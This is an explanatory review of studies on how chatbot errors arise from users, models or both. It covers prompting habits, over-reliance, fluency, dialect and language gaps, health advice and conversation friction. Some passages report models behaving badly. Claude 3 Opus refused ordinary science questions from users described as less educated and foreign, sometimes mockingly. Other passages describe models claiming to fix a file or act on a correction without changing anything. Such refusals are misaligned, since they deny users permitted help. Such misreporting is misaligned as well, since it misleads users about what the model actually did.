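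As a result, people can get more wrong answers from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone using the first model soon learns to ask it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. Someone using the second sees it solve hard calculus problems and trusts it with all mathematics. If that person asks ten questions each about arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, the ten answers about single-variable calculus will be wrong.

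In general, let *h*(*x*) be the share of a user's questions that are question *x*, and let *t*(*x*) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. Then:

Share of right answers = sum of *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions

A better model answers more questions correctly, but it can also change which questions people ask.

To test this on real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with the results of eight chatbots. When they gave equal weight to trusting wrong answers and distrusting right ones, people's expectations matched GPT-4's results best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as distrusting a right one, GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

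Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the best score under the second weighting was only 0.392, so the eight models were nearly tied. With such uneven weights, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This is better evidence that people struggle to predict any model's mistakes than that GPT-4 was especially misleading.

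The participants had seen only one earlier answer, and people with more experience might judge better, although *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People can also become too pessimistic. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than an error on a hard one. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word might therefore stop using it for work it does well.

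### Instructing a model like a person

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they tried to design prompts. Participants instructed the model as they would a person and drew broad conclusions from single trials. If an instruction failed once, they might decide that the model couldn't do what they had asked. But the same request can produce different replies, so one failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

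In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) considered two possible reasons why beginning programmers struggle to get working code from a model. Beginners might lack the technical vocabulary, or they might not realise how much information the model needs. The researchers concluded that the information in a request matters more than its style.

Models have become better at following instructions since 2023, but people still disagree about how to instruct them. Some students in the Copilot study wrote as much detail as they could, believing that a detailed request produces a detailed answer. Others split a task into several short requests because they believed Copilot missed details in long ones. Yang and colleagues found that models do miss more when a request lists many requirements, but splitting up a task risks the larger drop in performance that Laban and colleagues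 measured.

The students had learned their strategies mainly through trial and error, and sometimes from friends or social media. None mentioned using guidance from a chatbot's developer. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording. A person who does this may keep rewriting a request that the model can't answer.

People have also begun to state their requests less explicitly. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among messages that asked for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of the drop came from follow-up messages such as "Try again", which were more common in 2025, but the share also fell in opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Sentence fragments and pasted material with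 no instruction rose from about 8% of all requests to 17%.

Šekrst and Karlić think users have come to expect the model to work out what they mean. Users also became less polite, with "please" and similar markers falling from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%. So people seem to expect more humanlike understanding from the chatbot, even though they treat it less like a person in their manners.

Whether this causes errors depends on what people leave out. "To English" is clear enough after a passage in French, but a model can't infer from a question about smart locks that Maya's neighbour has no smartphone. The study didn't measure the quality of the replies, so it can't show whether shorter requests led to worse replies. It also used only conversations that people had chosen to share, and ChatGPT gained many new users between the two years, so the change may reflect different people rather than changed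 habits.

### Why explanations sound more reliable than they are

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option it chooses. A chatbot doesn't normally show this number, so users have to judge from the text whether to trust an answer.

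In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

| Model | Type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
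|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence was a useful guide to which answers were right, but readers did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers also overestimated how accurate the models were overall. The overestimate is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally have guessed too high. The figures in the table are more informative because they don't depend on the share of wrong answers.

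A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Readers did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better calibrated and could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that models may sound too sure partly because developers train them on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

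### The effect of a friendly manner

A chatbot's manner can also make false information more believable. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* reports an experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one of several sample questions and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

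People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the assistant seeming less like a machine, which makes people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

The experiment also compared three ways of prompting people to verify the information with a version that had none. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, and others could choose whether to click one. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

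People who choose to verify an answer may already be more sceptical, which could explain part of the difference. Because all the information was false, lower trust was always the right response, so the experiment can't show whether verification would help people tell true answers from false ones or simply make them doubt everything.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. The chatbot's tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!" Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

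The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, but it didn't significantly reduce their accuracy. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was largely a matter of personal habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites (pages other than chatbots and AI summaries) for all six questions, while 63 never opened any. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it. Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers chose questions with conflicting or misleading search results.

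Scepticism could also lead to errors. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when the answer was wrong but hurt them when it was right.

### Does explaining the limits change what people do?

People who know that chatbots make mistakes don't necessarily check the answers they get. The students in the Copilot study knew that models can invent facts, and they said they would verify anything with real consequences. Yet they mostly trusted the citations without opening them.

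General warnings seem to do little to close this gap. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that reminding people to verify answers from AI search engines didn't make them more likely to do so, and could even make them less critical. The experiment asked people whether they would check an answer, which may overstate how often they actually do.

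Lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson on AI improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson didn't reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that teaching people about AI and how to write prompts partly helped. The AI's advice then copied users' wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected the advice and made their final results worse.

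*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes plain reports of how a model is likely to perform, to correct the generalisations that Vafa and colleagues studied. These reports might help, but they would have to list the kinds of task a model fails at. Maya couldn't judge from an overall accuracy of 85% whether to trust the model's advice on locks.

There is better evidence that signs of doubt within an answer help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the exact wording. By contrast, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that explanations of an AI's decisions don't by themselves reduce over-reliance.

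Even justified doubt about a model's answer helps only if people can find a better one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people became better at judging which answers were right when the model's wording matched its confidence, but their own final answers were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. When people replaced the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

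## Which users meet more errors?

Suppose Maya and her brother use the same chatbot, and more of his conversations go wrong. He may write less helpful requests or bring harder tasks. The model may also give him worse answers because of his English or something he has told it about himself. Their error rates alone can't show why his conversations go wrong more often.

### How skilled users behave

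For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of "fluency", or skill in working with AI, in 9,830 conversations that people had with its Claude models during one week in January 2026. The index lists 24 behaviours that make up fluency. Eleven of them can show up in a chat, including clarifying the goal, giving examples, checking facts and asking the model to explain its reasoning. A Claude model marked each of the 11 as present or absent in each conversation.

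In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluent behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Part of the difference may come from length, since a longer conversation gives people more chances to show each behaviour.

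People checked less when Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program. They gave more direction at the start of those conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic notes that they may have checked the work elsewhere, for example by running the program.

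The index records what people did, but nobody checked whether Claude's answers were right, so none of these figures is an error rate. Someone can question a correct answer, or accept a wrong one after five rounds of revision. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the figures don't cover people who ask once and leave.

### Why fluent users' conversations show more failures

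In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) linked similar behaviours to failures. They sampled about 27,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT models, covering May 2023 to July 2025. They excluded two unusual groups, one built around a viral recipe for writing image prompts and the other apparently produced by an automated account in a gaming chat, leaving 20,969 conversations.

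Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript and rated the user's fluency on four levels, from minimal to high, and the task's complexity from 1 to 5. Three other models listed signs of trouble in each transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 used those lists to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had signalled the failure.

The most fluent users had signs of failure in 64% of their conversations, and the least fluent in 24%. Potts and Sudhof give two reasons for this difference. Fluent users attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1, against 1.5 for the least fluent. They also objected when something went wrong, which made failures visible. The most fluent users worked through the task with the model in 93% of their conversations, and the least fluent in under 1%.

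Of the most fluent users' failures, 59% were visible and 22% invisible. For the least fluent users, the figures were 12% and 86%. Neither pair adds up to 100% because there is a third category, "mixed", for conversations with both kinds of failure. These are the approximate numbers for every 100 conversations:

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of failure | 76 | 36 |
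| Visible failure only | 3 | 38 |
| Both kinds | 1 | 12 |
| Invisible failure only | 21 | 14 |

(The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

In the last row alone, the least fluent users missed more failures than the most fluent, 21 against 14. But if mixed conversations are included, the most fluent users had an invisible failure in about 26 of every 100 conversations, and the least fluent in about 21. Fluent users caught a much larger share of their failures, but they had so many more failures that they may have missed at least as many overall.

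An invented example shows how a group can do better at every kind of task and still have a higher error rate:

| | Errors on simple tasks | Errors on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent users | 10% | 50% | 80% | 42% |
| Novices | 15% | 60% | 10% | 19.5% |

If the novices had the same mix of tasks as the fluent users, their error rate would be 51%. Harder tasks therefore add 31.5 points to the fluent users' error rate and greater skill removes 9, which leaves the gap of 22.5 points.

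### Does fluency cause success?

To compare users on similar tasks, Potts and Sudhof fitted a regression. It estimates how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) change with one factor while the others stay the same. Success here means the models detected no sign of failure. The other factors were the task's complexity, the number of turns, the number of fluent behaviours and the subject area.

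Each step up in fluency was associated with 12% higher odds of success (*e*^0.111 ≈ 1.12), each extra point of complexity with 40% lower odds, and each extra turn with 21% lower odds. For a conversation with an average chance of success, about 67%, going from the lowest level of fluency to the highest would raise the chance to about 74%. In a second regression, of failures only, each step up in fluency doubled the odds that the failure was visible.

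It is hard to conclude from this that fluency causes success, because models inferred both from the same transcript. When a user writes "That's wrong, try again", the correction is a sign of both fluency and failure, so the link between fluency and visible failure is partly built into the labels. A user who gets a good answer straight away has nothing to correct, so they may look less fluent. The ratings also describe conversations rather than people, so one person could count as highly fluent on Monday and minimally fluent on Tuesday.

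Holding the number of turns constant is also a problem. A failure often makes a conversation longer because the user has to correct it, so two conversations of equal length may differ in whether a failure occurred, which is what the regression is supposed to explain. Without any adjustment, fluent users had more failures, so the claim that fluency helps depends on the adjustments being right.

Potts and Sudhof also point out that fluent users' successful conversations involved harder tasks. That would be true even if fluency made no difference, because fluent users attempted more hard tasks. A conversation with no sign of failure may also contain a wrong answer, since a model reading the transcript can easily miss a false statement that nobody challenged. The least fluent users rarely challenged anything, so their 24% may be too low.

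### Experiments with prompts and training

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning one condition. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They showed 1,893 people a target picture and gave them at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it in writing. Some people got DALL-E 2, others got the more capable DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which model they had. A program scored how closely each result resembled the target.

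People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. This splits the gain in two:

Total gain = gain from running the old prompts on the new model + further gain from the new prompts

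The old prompts did 0.0084 better on the new model, and the prompts people wrote for the new model added another 0.0079. About half of the new model's benefit therefore depended on people changing their prompts. The longer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

People at every level of performance seem to have adapted their prompts. The upgrade to DALL-E 3 helped weaker participants more than stronger ones, but Jahani and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much the two gained from rewriting their prompts. In a third experimental group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them before sending them to DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of the gain from the upgrade. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which made it harder to copy a particular picture.

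This experiment is good evidence that people's prompts affect the results they get, and that people can learn to write better prompts by trial and error in under half an hour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of skill, because the researchers randomly assigned which model people used but could not do the same with skill. It also measured how closely pictures resembled each other, and a chatbot's false statement is much harder to notice than a picture that looks wrong.

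Studies of training examine skill more directly. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared learners' sessions before and after training in one of three sets of guidelines. After training, their prompts fitted the task better and their conversations improved overall. The improvement was about the same whichever guidelines they learned, so some of it may have come from practice. *Prompt Coach* (2026) scored software developers' prompts before and after lessons from an AI tutor, and asked the developers whether their new prompts could lead to better code. But a prompt that scores well can still produce a program with bugs.

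A stronger test would assign people at random to training or no training, give everyone the same tasks and count the wrong final answers. Everett and colleagues came fairly close to this in their trial by showing physicians how to give the model a complete case, but they also changed the tool.

### The same question in different English

Comparing people by language has the same problem as comparing them by skill. Someone who learned English as an adult may ask about different things or leave out different details. Several experiments avoid this by keeping the question the same and changing only its English. They measure how well a model serves different users who ask the same thing, but leave out any errors that come from asking something else.

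Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, had 124 native and non-native speakers write over 12,000 prompts. Each writer received a task and the answer the prompt should lead to. On tasks with a correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. The gaps for the four other models were also about one percentage point or less, and two of them were too small to distinguish from chance.

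The gap was reversed on the one subjective task, in which the model had to work out the rating a food reviewer intended. GPT-4o got it right for 84% of the reviews by non-native speakers and 77% of those by native speakers. When it misjudged native speakers' reviews, it more often took them to be more positive than they were.

These small gaps apply to people who already write English fairly well. The researchers required English of at least high school or university degree level, and they removed prompts whose writers had misunderstood the task.

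*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied requests written in weaker English. The researchers took real requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of proficiency. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers collected replies from 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

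When one aspect of a writer's English was one point better, the model's reply was 0.04 to 0.14 points better. That is between a fifth and two-thirds of the improvement from using a model ten times the size, which was about 0.21 points. A writer who is weak in several aspects of English could lose more.

Content had one of the largest effects, but that effect isn't purely about language. At the lowest level, the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague, which left the request underspecified. The effect of mechanics is better evidence that the English itself matters. The effect of grammar is less clear, because better grammar went with slightly worse replies when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. The ratings are also rough, since they agreed only moderately with human readers' ratings.

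The models rarely copied mistakes such as misspellings into their replies, but a poorly organised request with a limited vocabulary tended to get a reply with the same weaknesses. This is a particular disadvantage for someone who wants help writing an email because their own English is limited.

### Dialects

Native speakers also write in different ways. African American English, for example, has its own grammatical rules, under which "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying". Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of the dialect to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other people checked that each version kept the necessary information. These are some of the results:

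| Model | Standard English | African American English | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |

(Losses come from unrounded scores.)

About four-fifths of GPT-4o's loss came from the 240 planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its accuracy on those problems fell only from 76% to 66%. The dialect may have affected whether GPT-4o worked through a plan more than whether it understood the words. The smaller loss for o1, which always reasons before it answers, fits that explanation. Newer models that reason this way may also lose less, but these experiments are from 2024.

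In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions using the grammar of six dialects. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the questions in African American English and by 1.6 to 3.1 points on those in Singaporean English.

The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 20%, but that figure includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This is misleading because it leaves out wrong answers that became right. Gemma 2B, a very small model, lost 21.6 points by this measure on MMLU questions in Singaporean English, yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions. As many answers had changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which can happen with any rewording when a model often guesses.

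The larger models did lose accuracy overall, and a few grammatical rules explain much of the loss. Pan and colleagues singled out three: using "it" where standard English has "there", leaving out "is" or "are", and saying "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect.

Estimates of how much accuracy drops for a single dialect vary a lot. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that accuracy on MMLU questions fell by an average of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities when the questions were in African American English. Pan and colleagues found a drop of about 2 points for GPT-4o mini across all MMLU subjects. The two studies used different subjects and models, and may have converted the questions differently, so neither figure reliably measures how much accuracy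 speakers of the dialect lose in everyday use.

### When the model knows who is asking

A model can also treat people differently because of what it knows about them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user in front of each multiple-choice question. In one of their tests, the biographies came in pairs with nearly identical wording and hobbies, so that only the person's education differed. These are the shares of 1,000 science questions that the models answered correctly:

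| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

The biographies hardly affected GPT-4. Claude's score fell 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian, but less than one point when it described a more educated one, so neither nationality nor education alone explains the drop. Llama did worse with every biography, including that of the educated American, perhaps just because the prompt contained irrelevant text.

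Some of Claude's losses were refusals. In the main experiment, it refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. For example, it declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, because the topic didn't match his interest in fishing and old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them.

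The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. In one, the user says his "talkin' ain't always proper". Some of Claude's replies were in the same dialect and described the speaker's own lack of schooling, which suggests that Claude was playing the character in the biography. Few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question. But many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have information about a user's background even when the user doesn't mention it again.

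Reusens and colleagues tested a much plainer description, telling the models only whether the writer was a native speaker. All five models then did significantly better for native speakers on the tasks with correct answers, including the two that had shown no clear difference before. When the researchers swapped the labels, only two models still did significantly better for the real native speakers. At least part of the gap therefore came from the label rather than the writing.

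### Health questions

Differences in service matter more when someone is deciding whether to see a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 208 patient messages in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. The alterations included typos, extra spaces, lower case, hesitant language and dramatic language. The researchers gave the models the original messages more than once to see how much the advice varied without any alteration, and counted only changes beyond that variation.

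Across the nine alterations, the models changed their advice on whether the patient could manage at home 7.3 percentage points more often than repetition alone would explain. Some of these changes were dangerous, because the models wrongly told patients to manage at home 4.1 points more often on average, and 5.9 points more often when the language was dramatic. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

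A small language model wrote the dramatic versions, so it may have altered some medical details, although the researchers checked its work. Changing a message to lower case doesn't alter the symptoms it describes, but it still raised the rate of wrong advice to stay at home by 4.6 points. Overall accuracy didn't change, so the models presumably made fewer errors of other kinds, such as recommending care that wasn't needed.

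Human clinicians may also respond to a patient's style. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore gives altered cases to both clinicians and models to see whether their treatment decisions change in the same way.

Newer models show a milder effect. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine. They wrote each question in English and Chinese, formally and informally, and with either accurate medical terms or the looser wording of someone with little medical knowledge. A model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how much important information was missing.

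The looser wording raised that score by 0.12 points. The answers left out more explanation and gave fewer concrete next steps, but two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. The choice of model mattered far more, as the best and worst models differed by 0.79 points. Informal wording made almost no difference, and questions in Chinese got slightly more complete answers than questions in English.

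Part of the 0.12-point difference may be reasonable. Someone who asks in everyday words whether they can still have a vaccine may not want to know how it produces immunity, but an answer without that explanation is scored as incomplete. Leaving out what the person should do next is harder to defend.

Every version of a question in *MIRA* asked for the same information. A real person who knows little about medicine may also fail to mention a symptom, or ask about a harmless one and ignore the one that matters. The resulting errors would add to the 0.12 points, but an experiment that keeps the question fixed can't measure them.

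## In real conversations, is the user, the model or both at fault?

Experiments can keep a question fixed and change one thing about how it is presented to the model. In ordinary use, people choose their own questions, decide how much to say and react to the replies, so a bad outcome can have several causes.

In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, a user asked for a comic YouTube script answering the web's most asked questions, "but it's the NK". The model wrote about North Korea. The user explained that NK meant the Night King, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, and the model rewrote the script. The user's abbreviation was ambiguous, and the model picked a meaning without asking.

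### Friction in 250,000 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversation as an example of friction, meaning any event that slows or blocks the user's progress towards the goal. The Stanford University researchers studied 249,834 conversations with Claude over two weeks in April and May 2026 and found friction in 49.7% of them.

| Source of friction | Main causes | Share of conversations with friction | Out of every 100 conversations |
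|---|---|---|---|
| User | incomplete or vague requests | 19.4% | 10 |
| Model | limits on what it can do, made-up information | 38.6% | 19 |
| Both | an incomplete request that the model then misinterprets | 42.0% | 21 |

The 49.7% figure measures friction, not errors. Friction includes rounds of clarification, so a model that asks a useful question can add to the total. Longer conversations also leave more room for friction, and those about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial tasks.

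### Labels that the researchers could not check

Anthropic supplied the data without letting Shao and colleagues read any conversations. The researchers wrote questions, including whether the root cause of the friction was the user, the AI or both. A Claude model answered the questions for every conversation, and Anthropic's software grouped similar answers into clusters. The researchers saw only each cluster's size, description and overlap with other clusters.

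The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. At first, the model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. They rewrote the questions until the model matched all ten labels for each one.

That is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers adjusted the wording to fit those same ten conversations. Even with ten new conversations, a model that labels 80% of conversations correctly would label all ten correctly about 11% of the time. And if only half of the ten contained friction, as in the main data, only about five tested how well the model identifies the source of friction.

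A question that works on WildChat may also fail on other conversations. Anthropic (2026), which gave three research groups access to its data in this way, reports that some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

The instructions for naming the clusters may also have influenced the results. They gave "User underspecification", "AI hallucination", "Mutual misalignment" and "AI capability limit" as examples, and the main causes in the results closely match that list. It is plausible that users and models often both contribute to friction, but the exact split is uncertain. A labeller could attribute the friction in the Night King conversation to the user or to both parties, depending on whether they expect a model to ask what an abbreviation means.

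### Which responses get a conversation back on track?

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users took active steps to deal with it. In 49.7%, they repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or pasting in missing text. In 22.3%, they repeated or reworded their request. They started again in the same chat in only 0.8%, and the data don't show how many people left and opened a new one.

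The labelling model also classified the friction as productive, unproductive or mixed. Friction counted as productive if it led to clarification, deeper understanding or better output. Friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations in which the user challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% of those in which the user asked for something simpler, and 76.8% of those in which the user corrected a factual error. For direct repairs as a whole, the figure was 61.8%.

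Shao and colleagues conclude that rewording works less well, but for rewording they report how often the friction was unproductive, not how often it was productive. It was unproductive in 19.8% of conversations where people only changed their wording. The other 80.2% were productive or mixed, so the productive share could be almost as high as for challenging the model's reasoning, or much lower. The unproductive share was highest, at 40.4%, when people reworded a request after removing an image.

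Even a large gap wouldn't prove that one response works better than another, because people choose a response to suit the problem. Someone who challenges the model's reasoning has usually found a weak point in it, and may know the subject well. A user who rewords a request may have no idea what went wrong, or may want the model to open a file it can't open, which challenging its reasoning wouldn't fix either.

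The definition of "productive" also favours some responses, because a user who challenges the model and gets an explanation counts as having obtained a clarification, whether or not the explanation is right. Nobody checked whether the final answers were correct. In another WildChat conversation that Shao and colleagues reproduce, a user asks whether a configuration file needs a name field. The file already has one, but the model agrees, apologises for the oversight and sends back essentially the same file. Someone reading quickly could take this for a successful correction.

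*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledge a correction with how often they change their work. The gap was small overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. The gap was clearest in coding, where a program's structure may depend on an early assumption. Users who correct a coding mistake therefore have reason to check that the code has changed, since a model may acknowledge the correction without acting on it.

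To find out which response works best, researchers would have to assign responses at random to people facing the same problem and then check the final answers. Until someone does that, the figures mainly show which responses occur with which kinds of trouble.

### Failures without a complaint

Users often don't react to a failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such cases in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. They found failures in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% had both visible and invisible failures.

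They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several:

| Type | What happens | How it might happen to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | She orders a lock because the model wrongly states that it has a keypad |
| Silent mismatch | The reply is competent but serves a different goal | She gets a good comparison of locks that open by phone |
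| Drift | The conversation moves away from the original goal | The replies turn to security cameras |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same reply | She rejects a lock three times and keeps getting it |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it | A lock needs wifi in one reply and doesn't in the next |
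| Walkaway | The conversation ends with the goal unmet and no complaint | She closes the window and still doesn't know what to buy |
| Partial recovery | A correction helps, but only in part | The new list has keypads but ignores the installation deadline |
| Mystery failure | The user doesn't reach the goal, and no other type explains why | She gets nowhere for no clear reason |

(Some of these involve corrections because conversations with both visible and invisible failures also received types.)

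The walkaway was the most common type and is also the hardest to identify, because people stop writing both when they give up and when they have what they need. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so the labeller has to guess from the quality of the model's last reply.

The figure of 79% also depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. A user who never writes again can't complain about the reply, so a failure there is almost bound to be invisible. In conversations with more than one user message, about half of the failures were invisible. The most skilled users' failures are also more often visible, as Potts and Sudhof found in their study of fluency.

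Users may also notice a failure without complaining about it. One user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answered Baltimore. The user asked how many murders Baltimore had and was told 348, then asked the same about Chicago and was told 492. The user then asked "which city had the most homicides?", and this time the model answered Chicago. The user never objected, but the follow-up questions suggest that they had noticed the contradiction.

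Models did the labelling here too. Three of them first tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, without the conversation, and decided whether a failure had occurred and what kind it was. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 read the same reports and agreed with Claude about whether there was a failure 94% of the time. When both models read the conversations directly, they agreed 86% of the time. The higher agreement is probably due in part to both models reading the same summary, and they could both be wrong even when they agree.

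### Would a better model have prevented them?

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, also reported that 91% of failures involved the interaction between user and model, and estimated that 94% of those would persist with a more capable model. The second figure came from a model that read the old transcripts and predicted what a better model would do, without anyone giving a better model the same requests.

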